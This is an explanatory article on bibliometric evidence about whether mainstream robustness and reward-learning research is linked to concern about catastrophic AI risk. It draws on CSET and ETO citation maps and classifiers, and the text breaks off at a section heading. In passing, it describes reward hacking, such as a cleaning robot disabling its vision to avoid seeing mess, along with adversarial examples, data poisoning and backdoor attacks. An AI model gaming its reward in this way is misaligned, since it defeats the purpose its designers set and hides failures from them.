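# Bibliometric evidence on links between mainstream robustness research and catastrophic AI risk

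## What would count as a link between robustness research and catastrophic risk?

Robustness research is the branch of machine learning that tries to keep a model (a program that has learned its task from examples) behaving acceptably under attack, noise or unfamiliar conditions. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation, including human extinction; many authors call it "long-term" or "existential" risk. Some researchers regard robustness work as protection against catastrophe. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) defines the risk from a hazard as the product of vulnerability, exposure and the hazard itself, and describes robustness research as the part of the field that lowers vulnerability. On that view, anyone who publishes on robustness is helping to prevent catastrophe, even if they never think about it. Bibliometrics, the statistical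 study of publications, can provide some evidence of how many of them have catastrophe in mind.

Three technical problems come up throughout. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model fail. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) mentions a stop sign with a few small, innocuous-looking stickers on it, which an image-recognition system mistakes for a speed limit sign. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, and it can occur without an attacker. Interviewed by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the machine-learning researcher Dario Amodei described a speech recogniser that does very well on unaccented American speakers in a quiet room and terribly on accented or noisy speech (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). Reward misspecification is a gap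 between the objective given to a system and what its designers wanted, and reward hacking is exploiting that gap. The same interview includes a human example of reward hacking, in which a dishonest house cleaner shoves the mess into a closet where the employer won't look.

Adversarial examples and distribution shift are robustness problems in the ordinary sense. Reward misspecification is often classified separately, and Toner and Acharya give reward learning (methods by which a system infers its objective instead of being given one) its own category. Reward misspecification belongs here mainly because one influential paper discussed it alongside distribution shift.

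### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems concerning accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI systems. It groups the problems by where the design goes wrong. A wrong objective may lead to negative side effects or reward hacking. If the designers know the right objective but checking it often is impractical, the problem is scalable oversight. A system with the right objective can still do harm while exploring its surroundings (safe exploration) or because its training data did not prepare it for the situations it encounters (distribution shift).

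The paper illustrates all of this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it can disable its own vision. If it learned to clean on factory floors, it may use chemicals far too harsh for an office. The paper also describes distribution shift more formally, as a model learning from data with distribution *p*₀ and then having to work on data with distribution *p*\*. The model succeeds if it often performs well on *p*\* and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a human.

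Adversarial examples appear under reward hacking, not as a separate entry among the five problems. They are included there because a reward computed by a neural network can be wrong on inputs that fool the network. Amodei and colleagues called them "just one manifestation of reward hacking", and listed attacks on machine-learning systems separately, as a related security problem.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* explains its choice of tone in the introduction. Public discussion of accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a misspecified objective, the kind of case that Nick Bostrom had made familiar. In its authors' opinion, accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, and invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper, described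 its five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

Amodei gave Baum a fuller account in the interview that Conn published. In the machine-learning literature he had found work on each problem, but it was scattered, with few connections, and often tied to one application. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing from outside the field, offered long-range warnings that Amodei found thought-provoking but could not test. He wanted a "middle space" in which a researcher could propose a problem, run an experiment and revise. The paper's tone also affected sceptics. Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI, praised the paper in the press, and Amodei thought that much of the earlier doubt had been about vagueness, since people did not see how anyone could work on the subject.

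None of this means that the authors had dropped the long-term concern. Amodei told Baum that if the same problems arose in a system more powerful than humans, the result would be some of the scenarios Bostrom describes. The paper itself presents the work as useful against both short- and long-term risks, and its conclusion allows that the risk of "larger accidents" is hard to gauge. So this is a document with a partly long-term purpose and very little long-term vocabulary. A researcher can cite it for its discussion of distribution shift and have no interest in superintelligence at all. (On the citation map that Toner and Acharya used, it sits outside the robustness clusters, among papers on AI risks and futures.)

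A technical paper's silence about catastrophe is rather weak evidence about why someone wrote it. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that he and his colleagues had written the paper for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states in its preface that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

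### Five kinds of link

The question is whether the large mainstream literature on these problems is connected to concern about catastrophe or only shares vocabulary with it. "Connected" could mean several things, and a hypothetical paper helps to distinguish them. Suppose a team trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one hospital. The model is less accurate on X-rays from a second hospital, which has different scanners, and the team proposes a training method that recovers half of the lost accuracy.

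One possible link is a *shared label*, where a team lists "AI safety" among its paper's keywords or presents the paper at a workshop with those words in the title. Using the label takes little effort, and the team may mean only the safety of patients, for example.

A robustness paper shares a topic with catastrophic risk research if it studies distribution shift, even if it uses terms such as "covariate shift" or "generalisation across sites" and none from the safety literature. Researchers who worry that a powerful AI system will behave well in testing and badly after release are working on a version of the same problem, though the two groups may not know of each other.

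*Citation.* The X-ray paper cites *Concrete Problems* in its opening sentence to show that distribution shift is a recognised hazard. A citation link can also run the other way, if an author who writes about catastrophe cites the X-ray paper as evidence that models fail in new settings. The X-ray team could be unaware of that link, since citations are directed, as *Mapping scientific communities at scale* (2025) explains, while co-authorship is mutual.

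The link may be through *shared authors*, if one member of the X-ray paper's team also publishes on catastrophic risk or has written a paper with someone who does. The paper's text may show no sign of the connection.

*Stated motivation or engagement.* The researchers write that they chose the problem because the same failure in a more powerful system could be disastrous, or they discuss an argument to that effect and respond to it. Engagement of the second kind is the stronger link. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) rates how far papers in AI ethics and AI safety engage with the other field. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it names or cites it in passing, 3 if it engages with the field's positions, and 4 if those positions are its central topic. If the same scale were applied to engagement with catastrophic risk,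 the citation in the opening sentence would score 2, as would a single line of motivation. To score 3, a paper would have to discuss what someone has claimed about catastrophe.

The X-ray paper as first described shares only a topic with the catastrophic-risk literature. If it cited *Concrete Problems*, it would also have a citation link, even though the team's purpose would still be to help hospitals. In another version, an author fears catastrophe and publishes on it elsewhere but doesn't mention it in the medical paper. That version shares a topic and an author with the catastrophic-risk literature, but no label, citation or stated motive. A motive that an author never puts in print falls outside all five links, so no study of publications will find it.

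### How bibliometric studies look for the links

Every bibliometric study needs a corpus, the set of papers it analyses. Petrovich, in *Science mapping*, describes the usual ways to assemble one: use a database's subject categories, write a search query with the help of experts, or infer the boundaries from connections between papers. Each can miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones, and in Petrovich's view there is no purely objective boundary to check them against. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made an early attempt to quantify the field and found a significant increase in research activity since 2015. This increase is compatible with any of the five links, or with no link beyond a shared label. The methods below can distinguish these possibilities to some degree.

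| Method | What it works from | Links it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Citation clustering | Reference lists | Citation, for groups of papers more than for single ones |
| Keyword search | Words in titles and abstracts | Shared label; shared topic if the wording matches |
| Trained classifier | Text, plus examples that people have labelled | Shared topic |
| Topic modelling | Patterns of wording across the corpus | Shared topic |
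| Co-authorship network | Lists of authors | Shared authors |
| Hand coding | Whatever the coders have in front of them | Potentially all five |

Citation clustering sorts papers into research clusters, groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers in other groups. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used this method to sort a collection with roughly 90 percent of the world's scientific literature. The X-ray paper would probably fall in a medical imaging cluster, because most of its references are to papers there, and one citation of *Concrete Problems* would not change that. To find that citation, an analyst has to count the references between clusters.

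A shared cluster can also overstate the connection between two papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes CSET's map, reports in *Big changes to the Map of Science* that some clusters had grouped articles on very different themes because one happened to cite another. Since December 2025 the map has combined citations with similarity between titles and abstracts. An algorithm then tries many random groupings and keeps the one with the highest modularity, roughly the degree to which links fall within groups rather than between them. ETO's *Documentation* gives a total of about 91,000 clusters. The new clusters should be more coherent, but two papers can now share one because they use similar words, so a shared cluster is weaker evidence of citation than before.

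In a keyword search, an analyst lists phrases and software returns the papers that contain them. Toner and Acharya included "adversarial example" but left out "distributional shift", because people use that term across many areas of machine learning. Their list would miss the X-ray paper. Adding the phrase might catch it, along with a great many papers that have no connection to safety. They included "error correction", which is probably why their first results contained work on spelling correction that they had to remove by hand.

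A trained classifier learns from papers that people have already labelled, then labels the rest. CSET trained one to recognise AI papers using the subject categories of the preprint server arXiv. Safety papers are harder to classify because the leading repositories have no category for them. ETO had to write a definition of AI safety research and refine it over several rounds in which CSET staff marked articles as safety-focused or not. A classifier trained on those labels will reproduce the staff's understanding of "safety".

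Topic modelling doesn't need labels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program called BERTopic, which turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups texts whose numbers are close. Someone then has to decide what each group is about. This method could group the X-ray paper with other work on distribution shift even where the terms differ, but it would not show who had read whose work.

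Co-authorship networks link people rather than papers, connecting any two who have published together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses such a network on the grounds that citations are a noisy sign of influence, while co-authorship shows collaboration and "full engagement" with a colleague's research agenda. That seems too strong for the present question, since a radiologist who supplied X-rays for a robustness paper may never have heard a co-author's firm views on human extinction. To keep the network dense enough to analyse, the study also excludes everyone with only one paper, which would rule out a doctoral student whose only publication was the X-ray paper. This leaves 4,564 authors, or about 22 percent of the total.

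In hand coding, people read each paper and answer fixed questions about it from a written codebook. Ideally, two people read each paper so that the researchers can measure how often they agree. The method is slow, and samples can be small. Under the plan registered for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), coders answer five yes-or-no questions about research practice for at least 30 papers from four areas, including robustness. In the pilot, one coder read ten papers, one of which was on robustness. Coders can also miss relevant passages if they don't read the full text. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted their 3,555 papers by the risks they address, the annotator worked from titles and abstracts, and so would have missed a sentence about disaster in the third paragraph of the X-ray paper's introduction. For the engagement scores, they had a language model, GPT-6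 Luna, grade the full texts. This makes it practical to look for stated motivation in thousands of papers, if someone checks a sample of the model's grades against those of human readers.

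## What did CSET's citation map show about robustness and reward learning?

In February 2022 CSET published a brief in which Toner and Acharya looked for AI safety research on its Map of Science. They wanted to know who was doing this research, where, and how it related to the rest of machine learning. By "AI safety" they meant technical work on identifying and avoiding unintended behaviour in AI systems, whatever the scale of the harm, so they did not set out to look for links to catastrophe. Two of their three categories, robustness and reward learning, still cover a good part of the mainstream work at issue, and while exploring the map they came across a separate cluster of papers on AI risks and futures. (Their other category was interpretability, research on the inner workings of models.)

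The figures below come from an earlier version of CSET's map and describe the field before August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. That month, CSET linked more data to its clusters, adopted a more stable clustering method and renumbered them, according to its *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters*. Toner and Acharya's brief came out after these changes but kept the earlier clusters, listing the closest match for each in the new map. Those matches are now out of date because CSET rebuilt its clusters from scratch in December 2025, according to ETO.

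### From keywords to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya started from three documents that summarise progress in AI safety: a blog post from the AI company DeepMind, a list of example research topics for a fellowship at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The DeepMind post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, sorts safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, according to the announcement *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The literature review and the fellowship both concern advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy listed the fellowship under its work on global catastrophic risks, so the categories came partly from people with long-term worries. Toner and Acharya then went through the general literature for papers that fitted the categories, which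 means a match shows only a shared topic.

They drew up lists of search terms from the documents. For robustness they used "adversarial example", "adversarial learning", "machine learning security", "safe exploration", "graceful degradation", "safety margin", "error correction" and three spellings of "failsafe". The reward-learning list mixed common technical phrases ("imitation learning", "inverse reinforcement learning", "human feedback", "reward learning", "value learning") with terms that few people outside the safety literature would use, such as "corrigibility" (openness to human correction), "wireheading" (tampering with one's own reward signal), "specification gaming" and "scalable supervision". The list omits "reward hacking", the term used in *Concrete Problems*. They also searched for "superintelligence", "AI alignment" and "artificial general intelligence".

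A cluster became a candidate if at least 5 percent of its papers contained a search term and at least 50 percent were AI papers. Forty-two clusters passed. Toner and Acharya set the search-term threshold low because a cluster could be full of relevant papers that used other words, and they planned to remove irrelevant clusters by hand.

The researchers filtered the clusters in two rounds. First they read 20 to 30 recent titles from each cluster: the ten most-cited papers, the ten with the most citation links to other papers in the cluster, and up to ten reviews. This round removed clusters on many topics, including visual navigation and electronic health records, and left 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each remaining cluster, estimated what share of the cluster was relevant to its category, and discarded clusters below 40 percent. The five they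 discarded were all candidates for interpretability, so every robustness and reward-learning cluster that passed the first round is among the final eight, which together contain 15,197 papers.

According to an endnote, the authors chose sample sizes that would put each estimate within 10 percentage points of the true share, with 95 percent confidence. The usual formula for this is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.1², where *p* is the relevant share. It gives about 96 papers if half the cluster is relevant, and fewer if the share is close to zero or one. The brief doesn't report the actual sample sizes or how often two readers agreed. The samples included only papers with English titles and abstracts, but that may not matter much, because a search with Chinese translations of the keywords found no further clusters.

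| Cluster | Main subject | Papers | Judged relevant (±10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| #3735 | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| #48621 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks; some AI for cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| #83739 | Testing and verification of machine-learning systems; some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |
| #5424 | Robots that learn from people and work with them, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
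| #24156 | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% (56% in the appendix) |
| #78510 | People training robots by teaching and feedback | 435 | 62% (59% in the appendix) |
| #54141 | AI risks and futures (not one of the eight) | 1,268 | 41% |

In the first six rows, "relevant" means only that a paper appeared to be about robustness. Toner and Acharya judged 96 percent of cluster #3735 relevant in this sense, but they didn't ask whether a paper mentioned long-term risk. The brief also doesn't report which search terms brought in which clusters. Counts of the terms "superintelligence" and "AI alignment" within the robustness clusters would have been a crude but useful measure of shared vocabulary.

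Even with this broad definition, the map showed little safety research. The eight safety clusters held less than 1 percent of the over 1.9 million papers in clusters where most papers were about AI. This share depends on how safety is defined.

### Adversarial examples dominated the robustness clusters

The three robustness clusters hold 6,154 papers, 72 percent of them in cluster #3735. The other two clusters add work on data poisoning (corrupting training data so that a model learns the wrong thing), backdoor attacks and testing, but both also contain papers on adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya called robustness the clearest and most cohesive of their categories.

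The two most-cited papers in these clusters date from the beginnings of adversarial-example research. "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2014), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, reported that changes too small for a person to see could make a network misclassify an image. Their own classifier confidently labeled pictures of a school bus and a fluffy white dog, altered in this way, as ostriches. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2015), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, described the problem in more detail and proposed an explanation. It had more than 6,000 citations when the brief came out. Toner and Acharya describe the start of this research as a surprising discovery about neural networks, without appealing to worries about catastrophe.

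The dates are consistent with that account. These clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014, and they grow slowly from about 2015 and very quickly from about 2017, with the United States ahead of China. *Concrete Problems* came out in June 2016, during the slow growth. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Acharya asked how meaningful the growth of safety research was, and whether its main cause was the founding papers or events such as the Asilomar conference, a 2017 meeting on the future of AI. We can't answer these questions from publication counts by year. The growth began before *Concrete Problems* appeared, which is evidence that the paper didn't start it, but the fastest growth came afterwards, when AI research in general was also growing rapidly.

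Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) provide some indirect evidence about who funded the work. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, they examined six large public funders using the map as it stood in October 2020. One of the top five computer-vision clusters that they expected to grow extremely fast was labelled "adversarial neural networks" and was probably adversarial-example research. The US National Science Foundation, the US National Institutes of Health and the European Research Council each funded an unusually large share of it by their own standards. A cluster on imitation learning was on the equivalent list for robotics. This is what one would expect of ordinary academic research in computer vision and robotics. Private funders may also have contributed, but the paper did not break them out, so Open Philanthropy's grants would not show up in its results.

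### Much reward-learning research had other motives

Reward learning fitted the safety label less well. Its three clusters, which contain 4,039 papers in total, are all in human-robot interaction research. Toner and Acharya left out the parts of that field unrelated to inferring an objective, such as work on robots' facial expressions or people's reactions to different kinds of robot.

They had the most trouble with learning from demonstrations, in which a robot watches someone do a task and tries to replicate it. A robot can copy a movement without learning why the person made it. Much of this research did not seem to them to be aimed at richer objectives, and they included it only as a borderline case. Learning from demonstrations makes up most of #5424, the biggest of the three clusters.

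Toner and Acharya knew of individual researchers who worked on reward learning out of concern about reward misspecification. But much of the work in the clusters seemed to them to be motivated by other goals, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. This is the brief's most direct statement about motivation, but it is an impression from titles and abstracts, and they did not code papers by motive or publish a count. The impression still has some value because they knew the safety literature and had every opportunity to interpret the papers generously.

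The most-cited works also suggest that these clusters originated outside the safety literature. The top one is a 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration, followed by two early papers, from 2004 and 2000, on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from observed behaviour what reward might have produced it. Publication in these clusters was already steady in the early 2010s, and it grew less sharply than robustness research did later in the decade.

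The brief gives inconsistent estimates of relevance for two of the clusters. The main text puts #24156 at 81 percent and #78510 at 62 percent, but the appendix puts them at 56 and 59 percent, without explanation. The difference for #78510 is well within the margin of error, but the two ranges for #24156, 71 to 91 percent and 46 to 66 percent, don't overlap. Applied to the three clusters together, the main text's figures imply about 2,900 relevant papers and the appendix's about 2,550. Both clusters clear the 40 percent threshold either way, so the list of eight would be the same. But the discrepancy is in the category that required the most judgement calls, and it affects the cluster that contains research on inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback.

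These clusters also cover only part of the literature on reward misspecification. Learning a reward from people is one proposed remedy, whereas a paper showing that a game-playing system had exploited a loophole in its score would be about the problem itself. Such a paper might well cite other papers on deep reinforcement learning (training large neural networks by reward) and end up in a cluster with them. Toner and Acharya did not count general reinforcement-learning clusters as safety research, though they note that even some reward-learning papers probably ended up there.

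### The cluster on AI risks and futures

The explicit discussion of long-term risk appeared in cluster #54141. Toner and Acharya described it as a "grab bag" of philosophical work on AI risk, AGI, superintelligence and the singularity, with a small amount of technical safety research. It also included papers on the philosophy of intelligence, public perceptions of AI and futurism. They judged about 41 percent of its 1,268 papers relevant, or roughly 520.

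Its most-cited work by a wide margin was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book that forecast machine intelligence overtaking human intelligence within a few decades. *Concrete Problems* came second, followed by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec's book is probably there for reasons that have little to do with risk, since Toner and Acharya suspected that many people cite it for "Moravec's paradox". This is the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for computers, while abstract reasoning is comparatively easy for computers.

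The cluster is about the future of AI, but it missed the search criteria because fewer than half of its papers counted as AI papers. According to *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI*, CSET trained its classifier on technical arXiv categories, such as machine learning and multi-agent systems. A philosophical essay on superintelligence doesn't look much like a typical machine-learning abstract. Rahkovsky and colleagues also treated all English-language papers from before 2010 as non-AI. If the brief followed the same rule, *The Singularity Is Near* and *Mind Children* would both have counted against the cluster.

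Toner and Acharya's selection rules excluded the one cluster they found to be mainly about AI's future and its risks. They included it in an appendix to the brief because its relevance was obvious at a glance. The AI threshold thus favoured technical research, so the eight main clusters are a poor place to look for work on catastrophic risk that might be linked to robustness research.

### What the position of *Concrete Problems* suggests

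Toner and Acharya wrote that *Concrete Problems* was by and for AI researchers and aimed to turn philosophical concerns about risk into technical problems. But it was in the same cluster as work by Kurzweil and Bostrom rather than with the technical papers. A natural reading is that the people who took it up were mostly already writing about the future of AI, and that robustness researchers largely ignored it.

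Part of this reading holds up given how CSET assigned papers to clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues began with about 55 million papers that each had at least one reference and one citation, and 1.4 billion citation links between them. After the clustering algorithm grouped these papers, they broke up clusters with fewer than 50 papers and moved each paper from those clusters to the one it shared the most citation links with, counting citations in both directions. As a rough rule, then, a paper goes in the cluster where it has the most links.

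Together with that rule, the cluster sizes limit how many adversarial-example papers can have cited *Concrete Problems*, though the brief doesn't include this calculation. *Concrete Problems* is in cluster #54141, which has 1,268 papers, so it can have citation links with at most 1,267 others there. If it had more links than that with the adversarial-example cluster, #3735, it should have been placed in #3735 instead. So at most 1,267 of the 4,406 papers in #3735, or 29 percent, can have a citation link with it. The true share was probably much lower, because many papers in #54141 are older than *Concrete Problems* or don't cite it. The limit is approximate, since the algorithm doesn't follow the rule exactly and the citation data have gaps, but it makes it unlikely that adversarial-example papers routinely cited *Concrete Problems*.

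The map groups a paper with the subject it shares the most citation links with, even if most of its links are with other subjects. Suppose a paper has 1,000 links: 300 with papers on AI futures, 250 with papers on adversarial examples, 200 with reinforcement learning, 150 with software testing and 100 elsewhere. It would be grouped with AI futures, although 70 percent of its links are with other subjects. This could happen to *Concrete Problems* because it covers five problems that different technical communities study, while people who write about AI risk in general may all cite it for the same reason. Its position on the map therefore doesn't show that technical researchers rarely cited it, or that most of its readers were futurists.

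Links across clusters are common. To test their method, Rahkovsky and colleagues looked at 1.6 million review articles, defined as articles with 100 to 1,000 references. On average, about 24 percent of a review's references were in its own cluster. *Concrete Problems* is partly a review, so it might be expected to cite many papers outside its cluster.

The clustering method is also a limitation. Rafols (2025), in *Towards multiple ontologies in science mapping*, notes that clustering puts every item in exactly one group, whereas factor analysis, an older statistical technique, can show that an item belongs partly to several. He also objects that algorithmic maps have no consistent principle, since one category groups papers by method, another by the objects they study, and another by theory. CSET's clusters are mixed in this way, as adversarial examples are a type of failure, learning from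 demonstrations is a way of teaching, and the papers in #54141 are linked by a debate. A paper on a technical failure that is also part of the debate could reasonably go in either cluster, but the map places it in only one.

ETO notes that clusters sometimes represent collegial connections as well as topics, because researchers may be more likely to cite people in their professional network. *Concrete Problems* might be near *Superintelligence* partly because the people who cite both know one another.

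Chance also affected the clusters, as Rahkovsky and colleagues found that the composition of AI clusters changed from one run of the algorithm to the next. CSET made the clustering more stable in August 2021, but Toner and Acharya had used the earlier version. However, each of their clusters, including #54141, had a fairly similar counterpart in the updated map. This similarity is decent evidence that a body of literature on AI futures had its own citation pattern, but weaker evidence about the position of any one paper.

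The brief doesn't report the number of citations between #54141 and the robustness clusters, which would help most. Without that count, readers can't tell from the map whether robustness papers almost never cite work on AI risk or cite it regularly but cite one another far more. CSET had the data, because Rahkovsky and colleagues counted the links between clusters to decide how close together to draw them. ETO's current map lists the clusters that most often cite, and are cited by, any given cluster, though it uses different groupings.

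### Distribution shift is mostly missing

Toner and Acharya's definition of robustness includes distribution shift. DeepMind's description of robustness research, which they used as a source, also names it, along with adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. But Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" off their list of search terms because they considered it too widely used, and they didn't search for "out of distribution" either.

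A paper on distribution shift could therefore enter the results only if its cluster qualified through other search terms. Some of the work in #83739, on testing and verification, may have entered this way. The chest X-ray paper would have had almost no chance, because few papers in a medical imaging cluster would mention adversarial examples or safe exploration, and the cluster might well fall short of the 5 percent threshold. The cluster might also fail the requirement that at least half its papers be AI papers.

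Adding the missing phrase might not have solved the problem. *Clustering scientific publications based on citation relations* (2015) compared clustering methods on subjects that its authors knew well and found that some topics they had expected to see in one cluster, such as the h-index (a measure of a researcher's citations), were spread over several. Papers on distribution shift may well be spread out in the same way, since the topic comes up in medical imaging, speech recognition, robotics and anywhere else that people use a trained model in a new place. If the papers are spread thinly enough, no cluster will reach 5 percent, however large the literature is.

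The choice of search terms affects the brief's main finding about robustness. Toner and Acharya suggested that the perceived prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. That is possible, but their search would have produced much the same result without any neglect. Among their robustness terms, "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" were the obvious names for a large, self-contained area of machine learning, while "graceful degradation" and "safety margin" are phrases from general engineering. The size of cluster #3735 is good evidence that adversarial-example research was large, but its share of the robustness clusters does little to show that this research was larger than research on distribution shift, which Toner and Acharya never measured.

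## How much does the answer depend on what is counted as AI safety?

CSET's brief may have found so little safety research partly because it left out the usual names for distribution shift. ETO has since used a broader definition and found much more. ETO's Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends, lists 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organisation. These are 21 percent of the AI safety articles it counts, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) puts articles on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly 10 percent of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, of which just under 3 percent are about safety.

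Earlier editions gave smaller totals. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) estimated about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) estimated about 45,000 for 2018–2023. Both totals were about 2 percent of AI research. The editions are hard to compare. The percentages in the 2025 post imply about 13,500 US articles, more than in the newest edition, even though US output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. ETO revised its records of where authors work between those two editions.

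Any of these totals could be quoted as the amount of AI safety work, but the share related to catastrophic risk depends on how AI safety is defined.

### ETO's definition names robustness

According to ETO, AI safety research tries to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. The definition doesn't mention the scale of the harm. The topics ETO ordinarily counts include robustness (adversarial inputs, generalisation, distribution shift and noisy or corrupted data), reward specification, explainability, bias and monitoring.

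The chest X-ray paper should qualify, since its main subject is a model that fails in a new hospital. But an annotator might well reject it if the team presented the same training method as a way to get a better score. ETO leaves out research on improving accuracy in general, and considers a paper less likely to count if it relies on benchmark gains to show its value.

The exclusions affect writing about catastrophe more. Research agendas ordinarily don't count, so the definition, read literally, rules out both *Concrete Problems* and *ARCHES*. Papers that address public policy or mainly reframe a problem are less likely to count. Side effects must also follow directly from what a deployed system does. ETO's example of an effect that is too indirect is large-scale AI deployment eventually destabilising certain types of governments, which is the kind of outcome some people who worry about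 catastrophe have in mind. A study of hospital scanners therefore fits this definition better than much of the literature on human extinction. ETO warns that readers most concerned about longer-term risks may be thinking of a different body of research.

A classifier applies the definition to millions of papers. To build it, ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles from their titles and abstracts. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these and agreed with the original label 75 percent of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, most of which match particular words in the title, abstract or venue, or a range of publication years. ETO trained the classifier on the provisional labels these rules produced, so the method has much in common with a keyword search.

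ETO tested the classifier on articles that staff had marked as relevant or not. Staff had marked as relevant about 73 percent of the articles it flagged (its precision), and it flagged about 80 percent of all the articles they had marked as relevant (its recall). These scores and ETO's average score for both classes imply that about 31 percent of the test articles were marked as relevant. If the double-marked articles had a similar mix, two people marking at random in those proportions would have agreed about 57 percent of the time, so the actual agreement of 75 percent is only moderate.

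The 31 percent also matters for the total of 56,000. The classifier flags only about 3 percent of AI articles in the full literature, and false positives tend to make up more of the results when relevant articles are rarer. More than a quarter of the 56,000 could be mislabelled. On the other hand, ETO drew some of the test articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where irrelevant papers are probably harder to spot than elsewhere. ETO has released the classifier's labels for use with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, so others could check a sample.

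ETO's 2024 post also listed some prominent clusters of safety research, including data poisoning, explainable machine learning, algorithmic fairness, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. *Concrete Problems* had recommended similar work on out-of-distribution detection. Work related to distribution shift was mostly missing from CSET's 2022 results but prominent in ETO's because the two defined AI safety differently. Neither result shows whether the people who study out-of-distribution detection are worried about catastrophe.

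### "Safety" and "robustness" are common words in AI research

In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) combined keywords with CSET's citation clusters to find research on trustworthy AI. They took 13 terms, including "safety", "security", "robustness", "reliability", "fairness" and "privacy", from a risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In CSET's corpus, 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, or 14 percent of all AI papers, used at least one of the terms in the title or abstract.

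Many of those papers had nothing to do with trustworthy AI. "Safety" matched research that used AI to check whether cyclists wore helmets, and "security" matched research on food security. Toney and Probasco therefore used the papers only to find clusters, and kept the 18 clusters in which at least 25 percent of the papers contained a search term. Six of these were about adversarial attacks, including ways to fool face and iris scanners, and another was about estimating a model's uncertainty. None was mainly about learning rewards from people. None of the 13 search terms refers to catastrophe either, so there was no reason to expect the search to find the literature on AI's long-term risks.

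Using clusters did capture relevant papers that keywords miss. Only half of the papers in the largest adversarial-attack cluster contained any of the 13 terms, even though some of the terms were very general. "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", one of the founding papers of robustness research, counted as a keyword paper only because it used the word "interpretable", so a search for "robustness" would have missed it.

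Toney and Probasco noticed that "robustness", "reliability" and "safety" were the most frequent terms in their papers but were rarely the leading term in any of the 18 clusters. They suspected that these terms were spread thinly across AI research, so they counted the clusters in which at least one AI paper used each term.

| Term | Clusters with at least one AI paper using it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 |
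| Safety | 9,120 |
| Robustness | 8,758 |
| Explainability | 1,802 |
| Fairness | 958 |

Toney and Probasco concluded that researchers in many areas use the first three terms, whereas fairness and explainability are more like specialist subjects. That seems right, though the counts exaggerate the contrast. A cluster is counted if even one of its papers uses the term, so a more frequent term will appear in more clusters even if it is no more widely spread than a rarer one. A null model that shuffled the terms at random among the papers would show how much of the difference was due to frequency. Even without one, 8,758 clusters is far too many for "robustness" to be used only by people with one particular concern. For example, a paper on a "safe and robust" controller for a wind turbine would use two of the three terms.

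None of the ten papers that the 18 clusters cited most is about catastrophic risk. Five are about adversarial attacks, three about explaining a model's predictions and two about federated learning (training a model on data that stays on separate devices). This is some evidence that work on catastrophic risk wasn't central to these fields, but the tenth paper had 2,288 citations from the clusters, so a work could be cited quite often and still not make the list.

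ETO later compared these clusters with its own count of safety articles. In ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, the 18 clusters contained 29,858 articles from the previous five years, and the Almanac had about 30,000 safety articles. The totals are close, but they can't cover nearly the same papers, because two of the clusters, on federated learning and differential privacy, are largely about protecting people's data, and ETO's definition of safety excludes most privacy research.

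### Separate searches for distribution shift and reward hacking

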